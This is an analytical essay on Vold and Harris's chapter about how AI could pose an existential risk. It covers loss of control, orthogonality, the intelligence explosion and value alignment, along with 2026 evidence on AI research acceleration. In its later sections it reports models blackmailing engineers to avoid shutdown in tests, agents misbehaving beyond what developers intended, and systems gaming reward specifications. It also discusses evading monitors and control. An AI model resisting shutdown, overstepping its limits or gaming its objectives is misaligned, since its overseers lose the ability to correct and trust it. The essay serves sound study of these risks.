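# Daniel R. Harris on how artificial intelligence could pose an existential risk

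## The chapter, its authors and what they mean by existential risk

In the plainest sense, an existential risk is a risk that humanity will go extinct. Many writers also count disasters that people would survive but that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Daniel R. Harris, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, and Karina Vold, a philosopher now at the same university, consider whether artificial intelligence poses such a risk in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, a chapter for the Oxford Handbook of Digital Ethics (Vold and Harris, 2021). They examine how good the argument is for each of three routes to disaster: people could lose control of a powerful AI system, powerful actors could race each other for a lead in the technology, or someone could use it as a weapon.

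The novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines might one day hold supremacy over the world, and the computing pioneer Alan Turing warned in 1951 that intelligent machines would eventually take control. According to Vold and Harris, the idea appeared mostly in films rather than academic work until deep learning, which trains artificial neural networks with many layers, brought rapid advances in game-playing, speech recognition and image generation. When they wrote, AI systems worked only within particular domains, but general-purpose models have since overcome that limit.

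### The authors and the history of the text

Harris holds a PhD in philosophy from McGill University and earlier degrees from King's College London and Trent University, where he studied philosophy and information systems. The University of Toronto lists him as a postdoctoral researcher at the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society and the Institute for the History and Philosophy of Technology. His listed topics are AI safety, AI governance, catastrophic risks, human-AI interaction and game theory. The chapter appears to be his only publication on existential risk from AI. He had a doctoral fellowship from Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council while he worked on it.

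Vold explains the chapter's purpose in *Karina Vold*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. She says she and Harris wrote the chapter in 2019 to convince philosophers, and academics more broadly, who in her view still needed convincing then and perhaps still do. She also describes it as a teaching tool and says that, to her knowledge, it has been cited over 30 times and used in classrooms around the world. The chapter is more reserved than its persuasive aim suggests. Vold and Harris promise to point out weaknesses in the arguments, and they find many.

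Vold and Harris must have revised the chapter after 2019, since it cites several works from 2020. Catalogues list the online version under Vold and Harris, dated 2021, and the printed version under Harris and Vold, dated 2024. The printed version is on pages 724 to 747 of the handbook. Vold and Harris do not say who wrote which part, so the chapter's claims are attributed to both.

### What counts as existential

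Nearly everyone who studies existential risk agrees that the term includes risks of human extinction. The narrow definition includes nothing else. Vold and Harris found only one author who uses this definition, although other scholars had described it as the most common. Broader definitions also include the worldwide collapse of civilisation, suffering on an astronomical scale, and futures in which people survive but permanently lose most of what humanity might have achieved.

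The chapter takes the notion of lost potential from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, along with his scheme for distinguishing existential risks from lesser ones. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom places risks on a grid with two axes, scope and severity. Scope is the size of the population at risk, from one person, through a region and the whole living population, up to almost all future generations, which he terms "pan-generational". Severity is how badly that population would fare, up to "crushing", which means death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. For example, a car theft is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and crushing. A risk is existential if it is both pan-generational and crushing. The grid leaves out a third variable, probability.

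Bostrom's first version of the grid, in *Existential Risks* (2002), had only six boxes, and its scope axis stopped at global. *A New Typology of Risks*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, objects to a later version that added a row for effects across generations, because personal, local and global describe how far a harm spreads in space and the added row does not. The objection also applies to the 2013 grid, but it matters little for the chapter because extinction is as widespread and as lasting as a harm can be.

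The chapter uses the term "global catastrophic risks" for risks that are as severe as existential ones but narrower in scope, or as broad but less severe. Vold and Harris give the thinning of the ozone layer as one example. Strictly, global catastrophic risks are the wider category, and existential risks are its worst members. Their clearest case of an existential risk is an asteroid on the scale of the one that wiped out the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. Pandemics are harder to classify because they could fall into either group, depending on whether enough people survive to recover. The chapter lists a large outbreak among global catastrophic risks and a global pandemic among the natural sources of existential risk. Nuclear war is similar. The world's arsenals could kill people in unprecedented numbers, but the experts whom Vold and Harris cite think a nuclear war is relatively unlikely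 to end the species.

The chapter deals mostly with extinction, on the ground that this is the least controversial category. Another reason to focus on extinction is that judging whether humanity has lost its potential requires a view about which futures are worth having, and people disagree about that. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) urges scholars to study human extinction separately from the ethics of extinction and the ethics of different forms of society. A study that keeps to extinction comes close to following this advice. The drawback is that it largely leaves out some of the futures people fear from AI, such as a dictatorship that automated surveillance keeps in power forever.

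Even the meaning of extinction depends on who counts as part of humanity. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, so descendants who had altered their biology beyond recognition would still count. Read literally, this definition might also cover an AI system that outlived its makers. The death of every human being would then be an existential catastrophe only if it also destroyed the potential for a desirable future. Vold and Harris avoid this problem by defining extinction risks in terms of the human species.

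### Direct and indirect risk

Vold and Harris also use nuclear war to introduce the distinction between direct and indirect extinction, on which many of the chapter's verdicts depend. They take the terms from Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). A catastrophe causes extinction directly if it kills everyone, and indirectly if it removes humanity's ability to survive over a longer period. The explosions in a nuclear war would probably not kill everybody. The greater danger to the species is that land becomes uninhabitable and essential resources run short, so the survivors die out over a number of years.

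In the original paper the distinction belongs to a model with three layers of defence. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience allows some people to survive and rebuild. The probability *p* that a given risk leads to extinction within some period is then

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

where *c* is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, *g* the probability that this catastrophe becomes a global one, and *e* the probability that the global catastrophe ends in extinction. Halving any of the three halves *p*. "Direct" and "indirect" name two ways of getting through the resilience layer, so they describe what lies behind *e* and are silent about *c* and *g*.

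To cause extinction directly, a catastrophe has to kill everyone, including submarine crews and isolated peoples. A gamma-ray burst could do this by striking the whole planet, a sufficiently deadly disease with a long incubation period by spreading wherever people go, and a deliberate agent by seeking out the survivors. A catastrophe can also cause extinction indirectly, by damaging the habitat or removing a capability that a society needs in the long run. One example is a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover.

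An indirect risk can still be severe. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify an asteroid strike as indirect if people die out because the dust it throws up stops them from growing food. An asteroid strike, the chapter's clearest example of an existential risk, may therefore be an indirect one.

Vold and Harris think AI is even less likely to cause human extinction directly than indirectly. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues had described a direct risk, in which an AI agent rapidly improves itself and then wipes out humanity to prevent interference with its objectives. Vold and Harris answer that such a deliberate, malicious decision seems to require something like consciousness or strong intentionality, and that AI is far from having either. This is hard to reconcile with their claim elsewhere in the chapter that AI systems have "motivations" in a thin sense, which they associate with the philosopher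 Daniel Dennett. A motivation in this sense is roughly a sub-goal that a system pursues on the way to its final goal. A system could therefore have removing people as a sub-goal without being aware of anything.

The chapter also uses the word "indirect" in two senses. When Vold and Harris discuss malicious users, they call a risk indirect because AI is just one link in the causal chain, and perhaps a distant one. One of their cases is a person who instructs an AI system to invent a deadly airborne virus. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify risks by how people would die, so in their scheme an engineered pandemic that spreads to everyone and kills them is a direct risk, whoever or whatever designed the pathogen. The conclusion that nearly all existential risk from AI is indirect draws on both senses, and a reader who thinks only of how people would die will take it to mean more than it does.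 Vold and Harris do set a minimum for AI's role. They are interested in scenarios where AI is a *sine qua non*, meaning that the disaster would not have happened without it.

Later work distinguishes AI existential risks by how quickly they unfold. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts the usual picture of a sudden, decisive event, often triggered by an extremely powerful system, with an "accumulative" hypothesis. This distinction is separate from the older one between direct and indirect risks. The asteroid, for example, strikes suddenly but causes extinction indirectly.

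### Accidents, structure and misuse

The chapter's plan follows a second classification, from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They started from the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. Misuse is unethical use by people, most clearly when they act from malice, as when they fake a video to cause political disruption. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that both categories lead analysts to focus on the last step before the harm. They wanted analysts to also consider structure, meaning how a technology changes the incentives and environment in which people make decisions.

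Their main example is the First World War. According to one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilising their armies. This helped cause a war that arose largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty, even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

Vold and Harris classify each of their three routes to existential risk as an accidental, structural or misuse risk. Loss of control is an accidental risk because it could happen without anyone wanting harm. The race for AI is a structural risk, and they include AI's possible effect on nuclear deterrence in this category. Weapons fall under misuse.

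The chapter's parts match the three perspectives less closely than its plan suggests, partly because Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant structure to complement the other two, and one event can call for more than one perspective. They discuss a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, which at first looked like a technical failure of the vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project, and a better vision system would not have removed that pressure. The chapter's parts overlap in a similar way. Vold and Harris discuss the malfunction of an armed system in their part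 on weapons, though it is an accident by their own definition. The first danger they see in a race is that developers will neglect safety, which makes a loss of control more likely.

Negligence also complicates the distinction between accident and misuse. *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, set off a discussion of unintended harm caused by carelessness. One commenter read the post as suggesting that such cases might make up most of the existential risk, and placed them between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah answered that "accident" need not excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX incidents accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah is right about ordinary usage, at least where a company has released a product. The chapter defines accidents only by whether the system behaved as intended, so negligence fits the definition, but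 this groups unforeseeable failures with those the developers had good reason to expect.

### Why the chapter gives no probabilities

Vold and Harris assess the arguments as theory, without assigning them probabilities. No event of this kind has ever happened, so the case for expecting one has to be theoretical. Guesses about when or how it might happen are subjective, nobody can check them against experience, and standard methods of risk analysis have little data to use. Natural hazards are easier to assess because, as Bostrom points out, humanity has survived them for hundreds of thousands of years, which is evidence that they are unlikely to wipe it out in the next hundred. There is no such record for new technologies. Vold and Harris still think it is worth separating plausible extreme scenarios, even very improbable ones, from science fiction.

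Others have been more willing to give numbers. Bostrom reported in 2013 that people who had examined the matter typically put the existential risk from all sources this century at 10 to 20 per cent, though he conceded that such figures depend heavily on subjective judgment.

The chapter does not fully follow its own rule. Vold and Harris rank direct extinction from AI below indirect extinction, and they also call the risk from loss of control "(very) low probability" without giving an estimate or method. Their four-premise argument about loss of control cannot be used to estimate the probability, because it concludes only that building a dangerous system is possible, which would be true whether the chance were one in ten or one in a billion.

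Bostrom gives a reason to be wary of confident low estimates in general. Suppose that an analysis *A* puts the probability of a catastrophe *X* very low. The analysis may be mistaken, and the full probability has to allow for that:

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A* sound) × P(*A* sound) + P(*X* | *A* flawed) × P(*A* flawed)

As an invented example, suppose an analysis puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million if it is sound. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the analysis is flawed, and a one in a hundred chance of catastrophe in that case, the possibility of error adds a risk of one in 100,000. That is ten times the original estimate, so most of the risk comes from possible error. Bostrom expects this to happen often with new technology and complex social dynamics, both of which AI involves. The reasons Vold and Harris give for withholding numbers therefore count against calling the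 risk "very low" as much as against any high figure.

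## Could an AI system escape human control?

Vold and Harris give loss of control more space than AI races or weapons because they think it is a kind of existential risk that is new with AI. Races and weapons resemble dangers that people already know from other technologies, such as nuclear arms. They lay out the case as an argument with four premises (P) and three conclusions (C). In plainer words, it runs as follows:

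- P1: People could build an AI system that has a decisive strategic advantage over every other form of intelligence.
- P2: If an AI system has such an advantage over human intelligence, people may be unable to control it.
- C1: So people could build an AI system that they cannot control.
- P3: How intelligent an AI system is does not settle what goals it has.
- C2: So people could build an AI system that they cannot control and whose goals conflict with human values.
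- P4: AI systems are likely to adopt certain intermediate goals that work against human interests.
- C3: So people could build AI systems that threaten humanity's existence.

C1 follows from P1 and P2, C2 from C1 and P3, and C3 from C2 and P4. A reader who rejects P1 or P2 can therefore reject the argument for all three conclusions. P3 relies on the orthogonality thesis and P4 on the instrumental convergence thesis.

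Vold and Harris note that writers have rarely, if ever, stated this structure explicitly. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), both defend the worry at book length without setting out its premises in order. Vold and Harris found the closest versions in work by the philosophers David Chalmers (2010) and John Danaher (2015), and drew on all four works for their own. An explicit version makes it easier to see which claim an objection applies to. For example, someone who thinks that a very intelligent machine would be kind can accept C1 and still reject C2.

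C1 depends on what counts as a "decisive strategic advantage". Bostrom means enough technological and other advantages to achieve complete world domination. In a note, Vold and Harris adopt a much less demanding definition, a capacity well above the human level in some relevant domains.

### The intelligence explosion

Historically, the case for P1 relied on an intelligence explosion that ends in a superintelligence, Bostrom's term for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The mathematician I. J. Good described the process in 1965. Suppose people build a machine that surpasses them in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine can design a machine more intelligent than any that people could build, including itself. The second machine is an even better designer, so it can build a third that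 surpasses it, and so on. If each machine uses this ability, an intelligence explosion follows.

Good's reasoning shows at most that each step goes up. It leaves open how large the steps are. Suppose, for illustration, that a single number can measure intelligence, that the first machine scores 100 and its successor 110, and that each later gain is *r* times the gain before it. After *n* further generations the score is

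*I*ₙ = 100 + 10 × (1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹)

If *r* is one half, the score never reaches 120. If *r* is 1.1, it passes 1,000 at the 25th generation. Every machine designs a more intelligent one in both cases, but only the second looks like an explosion. An explosion would also have to happen quickly, so the time each generation takes matters too.

Vold and Harris suggest that a system with general intelligence, meaning one that can use the same core abilities for a wide range of tasks, might be enough to start the process, even if it isn't better than people at everything. Their most modest candidate is a narrow system that is good only at specific tasks, including improving its own architecture. Bostrom calls this a "seed AI". When Vold and Harris wrote, this option required the least new technology, because AI systems were still narrow.

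They illustrate it with AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that improved by playing board games against itself. They concede that AlphaZero could not start an explosion, since it has no decisive advantage in a relevant domain and little power to change the world. The example is even weaker than this suggests, because an explosion requires an AI to get better at making AI. AlphaZero's practice made it better at board games, and a stronger opponent gave it better practice, but its learning method stayed as its engineers had written it.

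### Reasons it might not happen

One objection is that a system that could design a better version of itself might not do so. Vold and Harris answer with an argument from Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. A more intelligent agent makes better decisions, and better decisions help with almost any final goal, so a wide range of systems would have a reason to improve themselves. This answer depends on predicting the motives of an advanced AI system, which Vold and Harris soon concede is difficult and perhaps impossible.

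They set aside systems that engineers deliberately build to improve themselves, since such systems would obviously do so. That case has since become the important one because leading AI companies say they are building automated AI researchers, as Owen and Bye (2026) point out in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* A system whose developers tell it to improve AI does not need its own drive to do so.

Even a system motivated to improve itself might reach a limit. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio speculated that all forms of intelligence face a "wall-of-complexity" because of exponentially growing complexities, and that this might partly explain why animals with bigger brains than ours are not more intelligent. Chalmers lists motivational and situational obstacles that could stop a capacity for self-improvement from having any effect. Among the motivational obstacles, the disadvantages of improving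 might outweigh the benefits, as would happen if extra intelligence brought diminishing returns. Designers might also leave out the motivation to improve, or add a stronger one against it. Situational obstacles include a shortage of the resources needed for an upgrade.

Vold and Harris agree with Chalmers that nobody has a conclusive argument against these obstacles, but that it is far from obvious that any of them will arise. They conclude that an intelligence explosion is neither inevitable nor impossible. This is enough for P1, which claims only that a system with a decisive advantage is possible. P1 could be true even if there is a limit to how intelligent AI can become, as long as that limit is well above the human level. Bengio's point about large-brained animals would count against P1 only if it showed that humans are already close to the limit, and animal brains are weak evidence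 about what engineers can build.

Vold and Harris are less convincing about why the dispute is hard to settle. They think the difficulty for both sides is that nobody can predict what a future system would be motivated to do. But too much complexity or too few resources would stop a system whatever its motives, and evidence about the pace of AI research is relevant to both limits.

### Evidence of self-improvement in 2026

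The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Google DeepMind's safety report on one of its models, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found that AI has not significantly accelerated AI research from end to end, and that humans remain involved although some parts of the work are becoming automated. The company attributed the model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). AI writes over 75 per cent of the lab's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still need repeated human guidance or contributions, according to figures from the report cited in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

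In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, nevertheless called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that he did not claim the process runs on its own. Much of the apparent conflict with the October report comes from a loose use of the term. The News International describes an approach in which AI systems help scientists design, train and debug their successors, whereas in Good's series each machine designs the next. In the looser sense, AI can contribute a great deal to a new model while people still set the pace of development.

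Findings about another company, Anthropic, suggest a larger effect. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises its conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. METR found that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own work on AI research probably caused most of the acceleration. It observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

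This counts against the obstacles that Bengio and Chalmers describe, at least at present levels of ability. But outsiders cannot check it properly. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In an intelligence explosion, each generation of models would speed up research further. If AI doubled the speed of research and the effect then stayed constant, progress would be faster but would not keep accelerating. Mowshowitz thinks that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

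Owen and Bye, who work with the research group Epoch AI, tested whether AI can invent better methods, the ability on which Good's argument most depends. Epoch AI's test, InnovationEval, measures whether a model can discover a machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent paper it has never seen. The first technique used for comparison was a training method, developed by humans, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempts by recent leading models achieved 15 per cent of that technique's improvement in performance, even though the models ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computer time. A single technique is a small sample, but the result fits DeepMind's finding that AI is automating parts of the research, though not yet all of it.

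### Might AI never become powerful enough?

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity might survive. They start with a shorter argument that has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Each "survival story" is a way one of these premises could be false. In two of the four stories, AI never becomes extremely powerful, either because the science proves too difficult (a "technical plateau") or because humanity bans the research (a "cultural plateau").

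A permanent scientific barrier could make P1 false, but a cultural plateau, such as a ban, would leave it true, because people can refrain from building something they could build. A cultural plateau could therefore save humanity even if every step of the control problem argument is sound.

One argument for the technical plateau is that superintelligence makes no sense as a concept. Intelligence includes learning, reasoning, language use and creativity, and perhaps these do not add up to a single quantity that can keep rising. The illustration above, with its single score, assumes that they do. Cappelen and colleagues mention Bostrom's answer that a being with ordinary human thoughts could still be superintelligent if it had them a trillion times faster.

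Cappelen and colleagues also doubt that the danger depends on superintelligence. Millions of AI systems at roughly the human level could run large parts of the economy and control weapons, and strategic competition between them and humans could end in destruction, a route the paper calls "supernumerosity". They expect AI to reach that level because models have improved predictably as developers spent more on computing power. Critics reply that planning ability will not come from larger language models and that human-written training data will run short. Cappelen and colleagues answer that these problems may matter more for the next few decades than for the next few thousand years, the period they consider. They would not count a barrier that delays AI for a century as a technical plateau. Such a delay would not refute P1 either, since P1 has no deadline.

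A ban would have to last just as long. Cappelen and colleagues see three difficulties: people do not agree that AI is an existential threat, governments and companies have strong reasons to build it anyway, and each competitor bears only part of the risk it creates. A serious accident could change minds, as the Hindenburg disaster did about airships, but they know of no accident that has restrained a technology for a thousand years. AI systems might even argue for a ban themselves. Cappelen and colleagues cite the legal scholar Peter Salib, who argues that such systems will not want to self-improve. That reluctance would be one of Chalmers's motivational obstacles. Salib's argument contradicts the prediction that Vold and Harris take from Bostrom and Omohundro.

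### Why a more intelligent system might be uncontrollable

Much of the support for P2 comes from a comparison with gorillas. Bostrom observes that their fate now depends more on humans than on themselves, and attributes this to our advantage in general intelligence. Russell calls the human version of this predicament the "gorilla problem". If intelligence gave humans control over other species, a machine with a similar advantage over humans might determine what happens to us.

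The comparison is suggestive, but gorillas did not design humans, test them or keep a means of switching them off. A lone, unarmed person could not overpower a gorilla. Humans dominate gorillas through language, tools, organisation and numbers, accumulated over many generations, rather than through one outstanding skill. The comparison therefore supports P2 best for a system with a broad advantage that includes power over the physical world.

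Vold and Harris also argue that advanced systems are opaque and unpredictable. Their example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Some of its winning moves surprised its engineers and expert players, who struggled to interpret them. Vold and Harris reason that if experts cannot predict or interpret a system's behaviour, it could get out of control before anyone can intervene.

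Yet nobody lost control of AlphaGo. It could only choose moves in a game, and its engineers could have stopped it at any time. Unpredictable behaviour threatens control when it is also fast or has consequences that people cannot reverse. Vold and Harris do not define control when they set out the argument. The closest they come to a definition is a quotation from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 of a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere". By that standard, a system can constantly surprise its makers and still be under their control.

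The AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun have objected that such fears treat machines too much like people. Vold and Harris reply that the argument doesn't assume anger, malice, consciousness or even an unconscious motive to harm anyone. A system might cause harm while pursuing another goal, or give human life too little weight. They quote the physicist Stephen Hawking, who compared humanity to ants whose anthill is about to be flooded by someone who is building a hydroelectric project and has nothing against ants. This answers the objection about emotions, but it doesn't show that people would be as helpless as the ants, as P2 requires.

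### Losing control without an explosion

Vold and Harris note that recent writers have moved away from the idea of an intelligence explosion. Eric Drexler, a researcher on advanced technologies, argued in 2019 that a system needs no internal drive to improve itself if people have incentives to improve it. He also thought a system might become an existential risk before reaching superintelligence. Kavukcuoglu's description of AI systems and scientists building the next model together is much closer to Drexler's account than to Good's.

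Russell argues that humanity has so far escaped catastrophe because AI systems have had limited intelligence and limited means of affecting anything outside a virtual world or a laboratory. Vold and Harris infer that a narrow system could become an existential risk if it gained enough real-world power in a critical domain, such as stock markets or military decisions, and its interests conflicted with human ones. Another possibility is supernumerosity, in which people lose control to very many systems at once, even though no single system is more capable than a person.

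All this makes C1 easier to defend, but partly for reasons that don't depend on P1, one of the two premises that lead to it. A system that controls a stock market badly may be dangerous because of its position, even if it has no decisive advantage over anyone.

### Does C1 follow from P1 and P2?

Under Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage, P2 is close to a truism, because people cannot count on controlling a system that is able to take over the world. P1 is then the difficult premise, because it is true only if someone could build such a system. Under the definition that Vold and Harris use, P1 is easy to defend if chess is a relevant domain, since chess programs have been far above the human level for decades. But P2 then fails for chess programs, because skill at chess does not stop a person from turning off the computer.

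The argument therefore depends on which domains are "relevant". Vold and Harris use the word when discussing the intelligence explosion, where the obvious relevant domain is AI design. For loss of control, the relevant skills are those a system would need to keep operating against people's wishes, such as breaking into computers, deceiving people and planning far ahead. A system could be very good at designing AI but poor at these. C1 follows only if "relevant" means the same thing in both premises, so both must concern the skills needed to evade control.

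P1 is then the claim that people could build a system far better than themselves at avoiding detection and resisting correction. This is a much stronger claim than that a machine can win at chess, but much weaker than that one could dominate the world. P2 becomes plausible again, provided the system also has enough access to the world to use its skills. Vold and Harris mention such access when they discuss how an explosion could begin, but they leave it out of the premises.

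P2 has another gap, since it compares the system only with human intelligence. People can use other AI systems to monitor a dangerous one, so a system that outwits every human might still fail to outwit the AI systems monitoring it. P1 already refers to an advantage over every other form of intelligence. If P2 did too, it would be easier to accept and C1 would still follow.

The word "may" in P2 is also ambiguous. If it means that losing control of such a system is a genuine possibility, C1 follows. If it only expresses ignorance, the premises support only the weaker claim that, for all anyone knows, people could build a system they cannot control.

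The most dated part of the chapter is its account of AI's access to the world, which relies on Russell's picture of mostly virtual systems. Companies now deploy AI models as agents, which carry out tasks by using software and online services, and some of these agents have behaved in ways their developers did not intend. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026) that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June.

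These cases fall short of C1, because a system can misbehave and still be stoppable, and OpenAI knew enough about each case to publish it. They do weaken the protection Russell described, because an agent with access to real systems can cause harm without being more intelligent than the people who run it. They are also a poor guide to how well agents can evade control, since a company can publish only the cases somebody has noticed.

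## Would an uncontrolled AI system threaten humanity?

An AI system that nobody could control would not necessarily be dangerous. Its goals might match those of its makers or have no effect on people. Vold and Harris use P3 to argue that its goals could conflict with human values (C2), and P4 to argue that this conflict could threaten humanity's existence (C3).

### Could a very intelligent system have terrible goals?

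P3 relies on the orthogonality thesis. In the chapter's version, the intelligent capacities of any system are "logically independent" of its goals. Bostrom claims more cautiously that, in principle, a system of almost any intelligence could have "more or less any final goal", where a final goal is one the system pursues for its own sake. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, take "more or less" to exclude paradoxes, such as a brilliant system whose goal is to become less intelligent. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, and a system could have all of these skills without being kind.

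C2 requires much less than the full thesis, since it would be true if even one harmful goal could be combined with the abilities that make a system uncontrollable. However, C2 is about what people could build, and there might be no training method that produces such a combination, even if it is logically possible. This seems a small worry, since plenty of intelligent people have had terrible goals.

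Some critics think a superintelligence would know better than to harm humanity. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore calls the opposite view the "fallacy of dumb superintelligence". Bostrom had imagined an AI that covers the Earth's surface with solar panels and other installations, and the writer Michael Chorost replied that any system able to imagine this would know it was wrong. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues that a superintelligence would be better than people at moral thinking, and therefore benevolent.

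Vold and Harris answer with David Hume's point that nobody can infer what ought to be from what is. If Hume is right, a system could know every ordinary fact about the world and never arrive at a moral one. This is a weak reply, because a system could learn what people consider wrong from human writing without inferring it from anything. Hume's claim that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire is a better reply. If that is true, a system might know that covering the Earth with solar panels is wrong but have no desire to avoid doing wrong. Bostrom cites this theory in support of the orthogonality thesis but adds that the thesis does not depend on it.

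### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon think the standard argument for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its defenders mean general intelligence, like a human's but greater, when they claim that a superintelligent AI would escape control. They mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end, when they claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

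Müller and Cannon's example is an imaginary, vastly improved Go program whose only goal is to win. To be dangerous, it would have to think about more than the game. It might realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. They ask why a system that can think this broadly could not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. People do reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. A program that thinks only about the game might keep its goal forever, but existing Go programs are like this and they threaten nobody.

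In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) replies that all intelligence can count as instrumental. He agrees that a superintelligent system could reflect on its final goal, but he doubts that it would often change that goal. To compare two goals it needs a standard, and the only standard it has is its present goal. For example, a system whose goal is to make paperclips would judge the alternative of protecting ecosystems by how many paperclips would result, so it would usually keep the goal it has. Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the system changed its goal, and promise a great many paperclips if it did. The system would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

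He gives a similar answer about the Go program. It could consider the statement that killing everyone is bad, but if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the statement is false, and a more intelligent program would be better at recognizing that.

Häggström concedes that his reply fails if three disputed claims are all true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and an agent that learns them will act on them. He doubts that all three are, though he admits that his reasoning is somewhat circular because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. Even if all three claims are true, people might not be safe. If the true morality requires maximizing pleasure, a superintelligence might have to turn all matter, including human bodies, into whatever feels pleasure most efficiently.

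On C2, Häggström has the stronger argument. Müller and Cannon give good reasons to think that a system able to evade control could also question its goals. But to block C2, they would have to show that every such system would do so and end up with goals that suit people. Their charge also applies less to the chapter than to the argument they attack, because P1 and P2 are about a strategic advantage, and the skills involved, such as deceiving people and breaking into computers, are instrumental. Müller and Cannon are more persuasive against the assumption that an advanced system's goals must stay fixed. Häggström's reasoning suits a system with one clearly defined final goal, and an AI system trained on human writing may not have one.

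### The value alignment problem

The people who build AI systems could try to give them goals that match human values. The value alignment problem is how to do this reliably. Solving it would make C2 much less worrying but would not refute it, because people could still build a badly aligned system.

Vold and Harris give several reasons why alignment is hard. People are often confused about their own values, and cultures seem to differ in theirs. If there are many basic values and none reduces to another, designers have to include them all and deal with conflicts between them. Designers can also misstate what they want. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, but he did not want this to happen to his wife or his food. In an example from a standard AI textbook, a vacuum robot scores points for the dirt it cleans up, so it learns to dump the same dirt and clean it up again.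 Human values are also flawed. A machine that copied them perfectly would be as inconsistent and complacent as people are, and one that made today's values permanent would prevent moral progress.

Vold and Harris were unsure whether current systems' use of tricks like the robot's is evidence about more intelligent systems. The philosopher Thorstad (2026) has similar doubts in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Many of the known examples come from very simple systems, such as an agent that had to minimise the number of dry tomatoes it could see and did so by putting a bucket over its head. Language models understand instructions far better. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible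 moral reasons.

But the danger depends on what a system does, and GPT-4o's answer is evidence only of what it knows. In earlier tests by the AI company Anthropic, models from several developers sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to train this behaviour out of older versions of Anthropic's Claude. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations much like the tests reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

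Another weakness of training on cases like the tests was that it did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma, improved the test results as much and produced better results on a broader assessment. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment training can adopt different values, depending on the documents researchers trained them on beforehand.

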